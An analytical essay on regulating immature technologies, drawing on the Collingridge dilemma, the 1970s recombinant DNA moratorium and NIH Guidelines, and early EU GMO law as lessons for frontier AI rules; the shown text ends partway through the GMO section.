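# When to regulate an immature technology: lessons from recombinant DNA, GMOs and nanomaterials for frontier AI rules

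## The timing problem and the three technologies

Governments often have to decide whether to regulate an immature technology before anyone has measured its dangers. Three technologies from the past fifty years provide a long record of such decisions. In the 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, and American scientists and officials responded with a pause and then provisional rules. From the 1980s laboratories and companies produced genetically modified crops and microbes. The European Community, now the European Union, passed laws early to cover all of them, while the United States relied mainly on existing statutes. In the 2000s manufacturers were selling nanomaterials, which are engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, and regulators mostly stretched existing chemicals law to fit them.

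Lawmakers now face the same decision over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and people on every side of that debate cite the older cases. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect analogue. Vermeer thought the approach to governing genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible and may also pose great risks.

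### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at once, because a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, and hard to change once they are known. By then, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

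*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Those effects are now well known, but changing the car would mean changing the many other things that have developed around it.

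Collingridge advised decision makers to respond to the dilemma by preferring choices that they could easily correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, because people deciding about a new technology don't know the odds, or even everything that might happen. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure, since all of these make decisions more expensive to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

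Croy points out a problem with this advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it. Still, Croy argues that most technologies sit between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People can therefore make partial predictions, and they should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. That seems right, and partial knowledge describes what regulators faced in the three histories better than pure ignorance does.

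The dilemma is also more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but that regulators have often overcome it. They have done comparatively well where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a pollutant that chemists already understand, and where the risk comes from scientific research rather than products already in use. They have done worse where the harm works through a newly identified mechanism, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. By these criteria, recombinant DNA research is among the easier cases, and general-purpose AI looks like one of the harder ones.

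### Lock-in of technologies and of rules

Lock-in is a state in which a technology or rule has become too difficult, legally or politically, to change even when people know it is wrong. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how this happens to technologies. In the model, buyers choose between rival technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. An early lead gained by chance can then grow until the economy is stuck on a path that may not be efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily change. Collingridge called a closely related condition entrenchment. Its causes are political as well as economic, because by the time the harm is plain, many people and firms have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

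Rules become entrenched in much the same way. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025), by two legal scholars who argue against early AI statutes, describes how firms rebuild their business around a new law, compliance work grows up around it, and the people who do that work become a constituency for keeping it. Its example is a Californian flammability rule for furniture fabric, which became in effect a national standard before the harm to health from the flame retardants in the furniture was clear. The case is good evidence that a bad rule can last and spread, but it doesn't show that early rules do so more often than late ones, because furniture was not a new technology.

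*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) suggests that one can think of regulation as a technology with its own benefits and risks. If so, the dilemma applies to the rule as well as to the technology it governs. A legislature may find the technology locked in if it waits, but it may lock in the wrong rule if it acts early. By Collingridge's reasoning, an early rule is safer, other things being equal, when officials can easily find out that it is wrong and then change it.

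### What the three technologies are

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources in the laboratory. A biologist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, joins it to a piece of DNA from another species, and puts the enlarged loop back into a bacterium. Every time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign piece too. The added DNA is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the cell's DNA, so the result is not an even mix of two species, as Talbot explained in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Biologists worried about where the bacterium might go. Their usual host was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the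 journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) feared that genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or DNA from cancer-causing viruses, might spread by this route. They acknowledged that their concerns rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that they had few experimental data. Scientists who met at the Asilomar conference in California seven months later knew little more. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged that biologists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and less about whether the added DNA would help or hinder them there.

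The definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO) depends on the law. EU law defines it as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. This definition is process-based because it depends on how the organism was made, whereas a product-based definition would depend on the organism's characteristics. Researchers made most early GMOs with recombinant DNA, but modified crops raised different fears from laboratory experiments. People worried that the plants would pass genes to wild relatives, harm insects other than pests, or bring new allergens into food. Containment, which means keeping an experiment from escaping, is of little use for a plant meant to grow in a field. The Asilomar participants had already warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause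 serious problems, and they wanted research done before it began. Eight years later, Talbot still described inserting recombinant DNA into higher organisms as a field that researchers were only starting to explore. When European governments adopted their first GMO laws in 1990, they had evidence from laboratory work and small field trials, but no experience of growing GMOs commercially.

Engineered nanomaterials are made with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. In July 2004, a joint report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering explained that a given mass of material has more surface when it is divided into tiny pieces, which can make an inert substance reactive. At the lower end of the size range, quantum effects also start to change how the material behaves. The properties that made nanomaterials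 useful also raised concerns. Nanoparticles seemed likely to enter cells more readily than larger particles do, and the shape of carbon nanotubes, which are minute rolls of carbon, suggested that they might be toxic in the way asbestos fibres are. (The academies dismissed the more famous fear that self-copying machines would reduce the planet to "grey goo", because they found no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future.) There were so few studies of inhaled manufactured nanoparticles that the academies had to reason from air pollution and mineral dusts, and they found "virtually no information" on effects in other species. Some cosmetics already contained free nanoparticles. The category itself was questionable and remains so. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues observed in *25 years of research and regulation* (2025) that size is the only feature all nanomaterials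 share and that it may not fully capture the risk. In tests, nanoparticles of metals and metal oxides are sometimes, but not always, more toxic than larger particles of the same substance.

### A combined timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA |
| 1974 | The Berg letter calls for a voluntary pause in two types of experiment |
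| 1975 | The Asilomar conference backs a return to most experiments, with safeguards |
| 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues its Guidelines for recombinant DNA research |
| 1978 | The NIH relaxes the Guidelines and adds a procedure for changing them |
| 1986 | The US government decides to regulate biotechnology products mainly under existing statutes |
| 1990 | The European Community adopts its first GMO laws |
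| 2001 | The EU replaces its law on releasing GMOs into the environment |
| 2004 | The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report on nanotechnologies |
| 2011 | The European Commission recommends a definition of "nanomaterial" |
| 2018 | The EU's Court of Justice rules that organisms made by newer gene-editing methods fall under the GMO law |
| 2024 | The EU adopts its AI Act, which includes duties for developers of general-purpose models |
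| 2025 | California and New York enact frontier AI statutes |
| 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models take effect in August |

### The kinds of instrument

American recombinant DNA research went through most of the available policy instruments in about six years. It began in 1974 with a moratorium, or temporary halt. The moratorium had no legal force, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed and as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Public authorities can also call for a moratorium, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1976. It called for a six-month halt to the experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that needed the two highest levels of physical containment.

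The NIH Guidelines were not binding in themselves, but institutions that took NIH grants had to follow them. Private companies mostly did not need the grants, so the Guidelines did not bind them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 to close this gap, but by Talbot's account none reached debate in the full House or Senate. New York, Maryland and several towns and cities did pass laws of their own. In January 1980, companies instead got a voluntary scheme under which they could register experiments with the NIH and ask it to certify their methods.

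Under agency regulation, a legislature gives a public body general powers, and the body makes or applies detailed rules without needing a new statute each time. The US Environmental Protection Agency has handled nanomaterials this way. Rasmussen and colleagues report that it chose early on not to define "nanomaterial", and that it reviews chemical substances when they have structures at the nanoscale. A rule's trigger is the feature that brings something under the rule, in this case size.

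Some of these instruments are much harder to undo than others. After 1978, the NIH amended its Guidelines about every three months, whereas amending a statute takes another vote by a busy legislature. One partial remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because supporters of a rule then have to produce evidence for keeping it. But a deadlocked legislature will let good rules expire along with bad ones.

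A frontier AI rule puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, typically to test for dangerous capabilities, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers have often identified these models by a compute threshold, a minimum amount of computation used in training, as in California's unsuccessful SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Frontier AI rules include both statutes and voluntary commitments by companies.

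### Where the strategies part

Pausing, legislating early and relying on existing law all have serious defenders, and the Collingridge dilemma cannot settle which is right. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, applies the dilemma to AI in its usual form: early action is easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer but harder to address. These empirical claims may hold for some technologies and not others.

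The consequences of delay depend on who is waiting. A regulator who waits may let people come to harm, while a scientist who waits may postpone a medicine. Waiting brings knowledge only if somebody does the studies, and the Asilomar organisers noticed that the molecular biologists who built recombinant DNA did not, in general, do the ecological experiments that would show whether it was dangerous. People who write rules before they know which feature of the technology causes the harm still have to choose what will trigger those rules. It also matters whether anyone can change the rule afterwards, and how long that takes.

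## Pausing and then setting provisional rules for recombinant DNA

The pause in recombinant DNA research grew out of an argument about one experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and worried that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing DNA among people. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history, but he dropped the plan to put the DNA into bacteria. In 1972 his laboratory still joined viral and bacterial DNA in the test tube, using a procedure too difficult for most researchers to copy.

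The difficulty of joining genes had been a safeguard of sorts, and it disappeared within a year. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a way to join genes using a single cutting enzyme and then grow them in bacteria. Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began phoning him for materials, and he found that some had not thought at all about what might go wrong.

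### From the Gordon Conference to Asilomar

Boyer described the method in July 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine for a committee to study the hazards, and published their letter in *Science*. The Academy formed a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee's members published the letter that started the moratorium.

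The moratorium covered only some recombinant DNA experiments. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reproduces the main requests. Berg and his co-signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer chiefly those experiments involving genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Scientists were to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or "until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". For linking other animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, the signatories asked only for careful thought beforehand. They also asked the NIH to consider appointing a committee to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause therefore had a condition for ending it and a meeting at which scientists could decide whether they had met that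 condition.

That meeting took place over four days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. The NIH counted 150 attendees, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. They had to decide whether to end the moratorium and on what terms, and they soon got stuck. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines, and he complained that nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident. Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". He and the other organisers stayed up writing a statement that matched the level of containment to the suspected hazard, and in the morning nearly everyone accepted it.

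In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) notes that Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document. But the moratorium ended for most experiments about seven months after it began. The conference also produced an idea that Talbot considers a major advance, biological containment, in which researchers use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

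### Writing the Guidelines

The NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee, whose 14 original members were all scientists, first met the day after Asilomar and proposed using the conference's recommendations as interim rules. It then began writing its own rules and circulated a draft in July 1975. Most of the critics who wrote in thought the draft was too lax, and a new subcommittee rewrote it. In December the members met in La Jolla, California, and voted item by item on three versions.

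In the introduction to the finished rules, the committee acknowledged that "the hazards may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but that nobody could know them without experimental data, which mostly did not exist. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, described the La Jolla meeting as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

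Donald Fredrickson had become director of the NIH only a few months earlier and, by his own account, had barely heard of the enzymes involved. He had the authority to issue guidelines to the scientists he funded without consulting anyone, but he insisted on a public hearing because he thought discussing the issues openly was the only way to ease the tension and prepare to defend his decision. The RAC's chairman, who had telephoned him from La Jolla with the good news, returned to his colleagues looking deflated.

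The hearing took place in February 1976. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which sets the speakers' comments beside the draft, shows how far apart they were. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued that organisms would certainly escape and that the process was irreversible, since nobody could simply stop production as they could with the pesticide DDT. Daniel Callahan, an ethicist, found the draft reasonable and prudent, but said that scientists were morally obliged to do no harm and not obliged to do this research, so the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers". Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, thought the rules fitted the hazard and wanted them issued quickly. Donald Brown, another biologist, thought them far too strict. He pointed out that they required weakened bacteria that nobody had yet certified, and so amounted to an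 indefinite moratorium on isolating genes from vertebrates.

Fredrickson afterwards kept the RAC's basic scheme but made substantial changes to the draft. It would have allowed the release of altered organisms into the environment once tests had left no reasonable doubt of safety, but he banned deliberate release altogether. He also widened the ban on using DNA from cancer-causing viruses and raised the containment required for some bacterial DNA. He lowered the requirement for most plant DNA on the advice of a group of plant specialists.

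Fredrickson issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, although the NIH had not finished the environmental study that federal law required before a major action. He later wrote that he went ahead because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their influence over scientists, and opponents in various towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. The NIH also argued that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape if it did nothing. In its press release, NIH (1976) described the new rules as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and promised to send them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors.

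### How the Guidelines graded experiments

The scheme had two scales of containment, and each permitted experiment in *E. coli* needed a level on both. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that both were required so that if one kind of barrier failed, the other would still be there.

Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory followed the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2, only authorised people could enter during hazardous work, and nobody was allowed to suck liquids into a pipette by mouth, then a common habit. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of the surrounding building, so that air flowed in rather than out. In the few P4 laboratories that existed, researchers entered through airlocks, changed their clothes, showered, and worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.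 Staff had to decontaminate all air and waste before it left the laboratory.

Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, named after *E. coli* K-12, a strain biologists had kept in laboratories for decades. K-12 does not usually settle in the human gut, and the committee judged that EK1, the ordinary strain with suitable plasmids or viruses to carry the added DNA, already gave moderate protection. For EK2, researchers had to cripple the bacterium or the carrier by mutation, for instance by making the bacterium depend on special nutrients or die on contact with bile salts. They then had to show in the laboratory that the inserted DNA would survive in natural conditions no more than once in 100 million times. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 the NIH had certified a handful of EK2 systems and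 no EK3 systems.

The rules were strictest for what biologists called shotgun experiments. In a shotgun experiment, a researcher chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the mixture of fragments into bacteria, without knowing which genes are going where. Singer lists the minimum containment for each source of DNA, of which these are the main ones:

| Source of the DNA in a shotgun experiment | Minimum containment |
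|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants without known toxins or disease agents | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates without potent toxins | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, from embryos or germ cells | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, from other tissue | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

In his published decision, Fredrickson gave two reasons for assigning primate DNA, in the last row, the highest containment level. First, if bacteria made proteins from the foreign genes, those resembling human proteins seemed the most likely to do harm. A bacterium that made insulin would be useful in a flask but might be dangerous if it could live outside one. The second reason, which he considered more concrete, was that primate tissue can contain viruses that infect people, and a researcher who copied all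 the DNA in the tissue might also copy a virus. Embryos and germ cells were less likely to contain such viruses, so he assigned their DNA a lower level.

The level could also fall as a researcher learned more. A researcher who purified the wanted fragment to 99 per cent, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could come down one step on either scale. One who had isolated a single line of bacteria from a shotgun experiment and examined it rigorously could ask the NIH for permission to continue at P2 and EK1. A biologist might therefore need a P4 laboratory to find a primate gene but could then study it in a fairly ordinary one.

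The scheme was sensible, but it still rested on guesses. The RAC split eight to four over whether to lower the level for embryonic DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, and Fredrickson acknowledged that the levels for DNA from higher organisms rested on "risks having quite uncertain probabilities". Because EK3 did not exist, the only practical option for primate work was P4 with EK2. Brown had a point, since Fredrickson conceded that experiments needing EK3 remained under a moratorium for the time being, even though the rules let some other biologists resume work.

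Six kinds of experiment were off limits altogether:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease agents, from moderate-risk cancer viruses, or from cells infected with either
- deliberately inserting genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
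- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if that could undermine treatment
- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception

The NIH enforced these rules through its grants, without inspectors or courts. A scientist applying for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazards and propose a level of containment, and a committee at the scientist's institution had to certify the laboratory. The NIH's study sections, the expert panels that judge grant applications, checked the proposed level when they assessed the science. If the panel and the scientist could not agree, the question went to the RAC or to a new NIH office. Scientists with existing grants had to stop any part of their work that did not comply. The Guidelines also recommended that researchers describe their containment whenever they published, which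 Fredrickson expected to be "a powerful force for conformity".

Britain wrote its rules at about the same time. Fredrickson compared the American document to an extensive legal code and the British one to common law, in which a central body starts from minimum rules and builds on them case by case. The British did not prohibit any experiment outright.

### The case for the strategy, and why scientists complied

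Fredrickson summed up the approach by saying that "the scientists paused and then decided to proceed with caution". He thought uncertainty about a risk was a compelling reason for caution, and that scientists should respond the same way the next time they faced it. But he did not think uncertainty justified a ban. In his 1976 decision he called the added hazards "speculative and therefore not quantifiable", and considered them much less certain than the benefits. He therefore let most of the work proceed under deliberately strict containment, which the NIH would relax only when it had substantial new information.

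The argument depends on one mistake being harder to reverse than the other. The NIH could relax rules that proved too strict, and biologists would have lost only some time, but nobody could recall a bacterium that had spread because the rules were too loose. A short pause and strict initial rules therefore had option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Sinsheimer wanted more caution than Fredrickson did, but his point about irreversibility is probably the best reason for Fredrickson's policy. The lost time could still matter a great deal, as it did to the scientists racing to make insulin in bacteria.

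Fredrickson also had reasons for issuing guidelines when some of his critics wanted regulations. He wanted to be able to change the rules quickly as evidence came in, and he feared that formal regulatory procedures would prevent it. (As it turned out, the first Guidelines promised a review every year but contained no revision procedure, an omission that the NIH had to repair in 1978.)

Berg had defended the pause on simpler grounds. Biologists did not know whether the experiments were dangerous, some were about to do them anyway, and no rules existed. Interviewed on television in March 1977, during the political controversy, he declined to say whether he would do it again, but said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do".

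The moratorium was easier to keep, even for scientists who disliked it, partly because the field was small and many who wanted to enter it had to ask people like Berg for materials. Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the easy method, signed the letter, as did several of the most eminent molecular biologists, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have risked losing the respect of the people whose opinion mattered most. Baltimore, who also signed, put aside his own polio studies that used the technique.

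Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seemed to make a difference. The NIH paid for most of the affected research in the United States, and by January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had decided to apply the Guidelines to their own grantees. Companies were doing little research of this kind in 1976, and Grace reports that they followed the Guidelines voluntarily.

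The moratorium's short length also helped. Scientists knew when the meeting would be, and many expected it to let them resume work. Sixteen months after Asilomar, Fredrickson was already worried that the voluntary agreements were breaking down. The episode is good evidence that a small profession can voluntarily pause for a few months, but much weaker evidence that such a pause would last for years.

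### Cambridge and Congress

Many people outside the profession thought voluntary rules written by scientists were not enough. The best-known confrontation was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who liked to fight with the university, publicly invoked Dr Frankenstein, and the city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. About two weeks later the council called for its moratorium (three months rather than six, according to Distillations) and for a review board of residents.

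The board included a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. They visited the laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates, and heard at least 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended that the city allow the research, essentially under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council made the recommendations local law the following month.

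Congress had a harder time closing the gap that the Guidelines left for private companies. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the rules to all research in the country. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000, and prison, for violators. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, then rewrote it to create an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, that could license laboratories. Supporters of a federal law also disagreed about whether it should stop states and towns from setting stricter rules.

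None of the recombinant DNA bills in the Congress that sat in 1977 and 1978 became law. Fredrickson counts 12 over the two years, while Talbot counts 16 in the first year alone, perhaps because Fredrickson refers to bills to regulate the research and Talbot to bills on the topic. Scientists and their organisations had lobbied hard against the bills, and by Fredrickson's account legislators gradually lost their enthusiasm. Berg, who had started the process, told Congress that trying to govern the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists.

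In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. In a separate suit, opponents tried to block an experiment the NIH had planned to measure the risks. The court in the second case refused an injunction in March 1978, finding that the NIH had taken a hard look at the consequences.

### Whether scientists kept too much control

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists there that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. The organisers had deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, complained that participants had mainly assessed the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse.

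*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) brings together a large body of later criticism of this kind while attacking a set of AI principles named after Asilomar. Prominent critics, including the scholars Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, object that scientists decided what counted as a risk, defined it as technical, and then presented themselves as the people best qualified to manage it. In their view, the public could react but had no part in setting the question. Hurlbut argues that people in a democracy should decide together what a technology is for, rather than leave this to those who stand to profit from it. Jasanoff and Hurlbut have proposed new global institutions to bring in a wider range of views.

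According to Blue and Hogan, Berg replied that Asilomar succeeded because it focused narrowly on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He had a case, since the participants barely reached agreement on laboratory safety, and it is hard to believe they would have settled the ethics of altering human beings by the end of the conference. Defenders can also point out that control did not stay entirely with scientists. Fredrickson held his public hearing, and the RAC asked for lay members and got two in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist.

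The most interesting test was in Cambridge, where a board of residents considered the question and reached conclusions close to the NIH's. This counts against the idea that scientists had written rules only scientists could accept. But the board was judging an existing scheme, and the city could decide only what happened within its borders. It could not decide what the technology should be for, which was what the critics cared about.

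The critics' claims about motives are better supported. Grace finds that participants at Asilomar wanted to protect the public, but also to avoid outside regulation and get on with their experiments. Their later campaign against the bills in Congress fits that account, although some of the bills may well have deserved to fail.

Fredrickson made a different criticism, which may be the most damaging because it applies even if the question was purely technical. He thought the molecular biologists should have brought in other disciplines between Asilomar and the Guidelines, especially experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely it was that anyone could turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic disease. Leaving them out made the rules stricter than necessary, whereas scientists who were simply protecting their own interests would be expected to make the rules looser.

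### Whether Asilomar would have worked against a real danger

Grace examined the popular story that scientists foresaw a danger, stopped, and made their work safe, to learn whether it offers lessons for people trying to reduce risks from AI. Much of the story holds up. Scientists kept to the moratorium, funders adopted the rules, and laboratory safety improved while many newcomers with no training in handling microbes were entering the field. Berg believed that the open process also won scientists a good deal of public trust.

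Other parts hold up less well. The organisers were responding to experiments that people already wanted to do, and Grace finds little evidence that they were preparing for distant dangers. The dangers they did prepare for turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace does not treat this as proof that the scientists were wrong to worry, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions. But with so little danger, nobody found out whether the precautions were good enough.

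There is some reason for doubt. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed, and even good containment helps much less with some dangers than with others. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak. Those rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay an outbreak that could destroy civilisation by only about a month.

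The scientists would have had to stop the work altogether for a danger of that kind, and it isn't clear that they would have done so. They did agree to forgo a few experiments, but giving up most of a new field would have been a far larger sacrifice, and many of them believed that nobody should constrain science at all. Grace suspects that a shared sense of moderate risk, without strong evidence, might not have been enough to overcome their wish to carry on.

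## Legislating early for all GMOs in Europe

The NIH Guidelines bound only people who took federal grants, and Congress never extended them to anyone else. By contrast, the European Community's *Council Directive 90/220/EEC of 23 April 1990* required everyone to get written permission before releasing a GMO into the environment or selling one for release. When ministers from the twelve member states adopted the directive, nobody had shown that a genetically modified (GM) crop did harm. They still applied it to plants, animals and microbes, whatever the inserted gene was meant to do.

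### Why the Community acted in 1990

The European Community legislated partly out of fear of harm and partly to protect trade. According to *Biosafety worldwide*, a history on the Belgian site biosafety.be, several European countries had controlled recombinant DNA research since the 1970s, while others had no rules. The Community was trying to create a single market, and differing national rules would have obstructed trade in GM products. The European Commission, which drafts Community law, announced in 1986 that it would propose legislation and sent governments a draft two years later.

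In the directive's recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, the ministers wrote that living organisms could reproduce and cross frontiers, perhaps irreversibly, and that differences between national laws might distort competition. Protecting the single market was therefore much of the reason for legislating early. If the Community had waited, twelve governments would have regulated GMOs separately, and each set of rules would have become harder to replace as firms adapted to it. The decision to legislate early is easier to defend when compared with that outcome than with an imaginary one in which no government regulated GMOs.

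The single market also explains why the directive on releases did not let member states set stricter rules, a restriction that caused trouble later. A companion directive on GM microbes in laboratories and factories did allow stricter national rules. Under the directive on releases, a product approved in one country was supposed to be saleable in all of them, so a government that disliked an approved crop could keep it out only by arguing that it was dangerous.

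In 2001 the EU replaced this law with *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which kept the basic procedure but added time limits and compulsory monitoring. Lawmakers also cited the precautionary principle, the view that protective measures should not be postponed for lack of proof of serious harm. The 1990 recitals had mentioned only "preventive action", and the law article *Genetically Modified Foods* (2000) also describes the early legislation as based on prevention. The new wording probably changed less than it suggests, since the 1990 law already required developers to seek permission before anyone had evidence of harm.

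### How approval works

Under the 2001 directive, a developer begins with an environmental risk assessment of the particular organism in the places where people will release it. The assessment has to cover indirect and delayed effects as well as immediate ones, and any build-up of effects from several GMOs together. The supporting dossier is long. Even in 1990, the Council wanted to know whether the organism could outcompete its unmodified parent, which other species it might affect, and how people would eradicate it if it spread. (Organisms made by some older methods, such as mutagenesis, are exempt.)

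A GM plant moves in stages from the greenhouse to a small plot and then to larger trials, and officials review the results of each stage before they allow the next. To run a trial, the developer applies to the national authority, which must consult the public and normally answer within 90 days. Nobody may sell a GMO for release until it has been satisfactorily field-tested in the kinds of ecosystem its use could affect.

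The route to market involves every government in the EU:

1. The company applies to the authority in the country where it first wants to sell the product. It supplies the trial results, the risk assessment, a monitoring plan and a proposed label.
2. The authority has 90 days to write an assessment report. If the report is unfavourable, the authority rejects the application, though the company may try another country.
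3. If the report is favourable, the other governments and the Commission have 60 days to object, and up to 105 days from the report's circulation to settle their differences.
4. If no objection remains, the first authority gives consent, and the company can sell the product throughout the EU.
5. If somebody maintains an objection, the Commission consults its scientific committees and puts a draft decision to a committee of national representatives. Approval there takes a qualified majority, in which larger countries have more votes. If the representatives do not provide one, the question goes to ministers, and if they fail to decide within three months the Commission decides.

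These deadlines are less firm than they appear, because the clock stops whenever an authority is waiting for more information from the company.

Consent lasts at most ten years. To renew it, a company must apply nine months before it expires and report what its monitoring has found. Monitoring is supposed to pick up effects that nobody predicted, and the results are public. If new evidence of risk appears, the authority can propose changing or ending the consent. Products must carry the words "This product contains genetically modified organisms" on the label or in an accompanying document.

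A government can also use a safeguard clause to provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory. In 1990 it needed only "justifiable reasons" to think the product posed a risk. Since 2001 it has needed detailed grounds based on new information, or on a reassessment of old information in light of new science. The other governments and the Commission then decide whether the ban can stand.

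A separate regulation in 2003 created a central procedure for authorising GM food and animal feed. The new European Food Safety Authority assessed the risks, but national governments still voted on whether to approve products.

### The case for early law

The best argument for this system is that people cannot recall a living thing once it has spread, as Sinsheimer had argued about laboratory bacteria. The European Union repeated in 2001 that the effects of releases "may be irreversible". Officials who refuse a safe crop can approve it later, but a harmful crop may cross with wild plants for decades, including in countries that never agreed to it.

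The strength of the irreversibility argument depends on the organism. Oilseed rape can persist outside fields and cross with wild relatives, whereas maize seldom survives for long without cultivation. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to examine each organism before release, as the directives require, but a much weaker reason to refuse them all.

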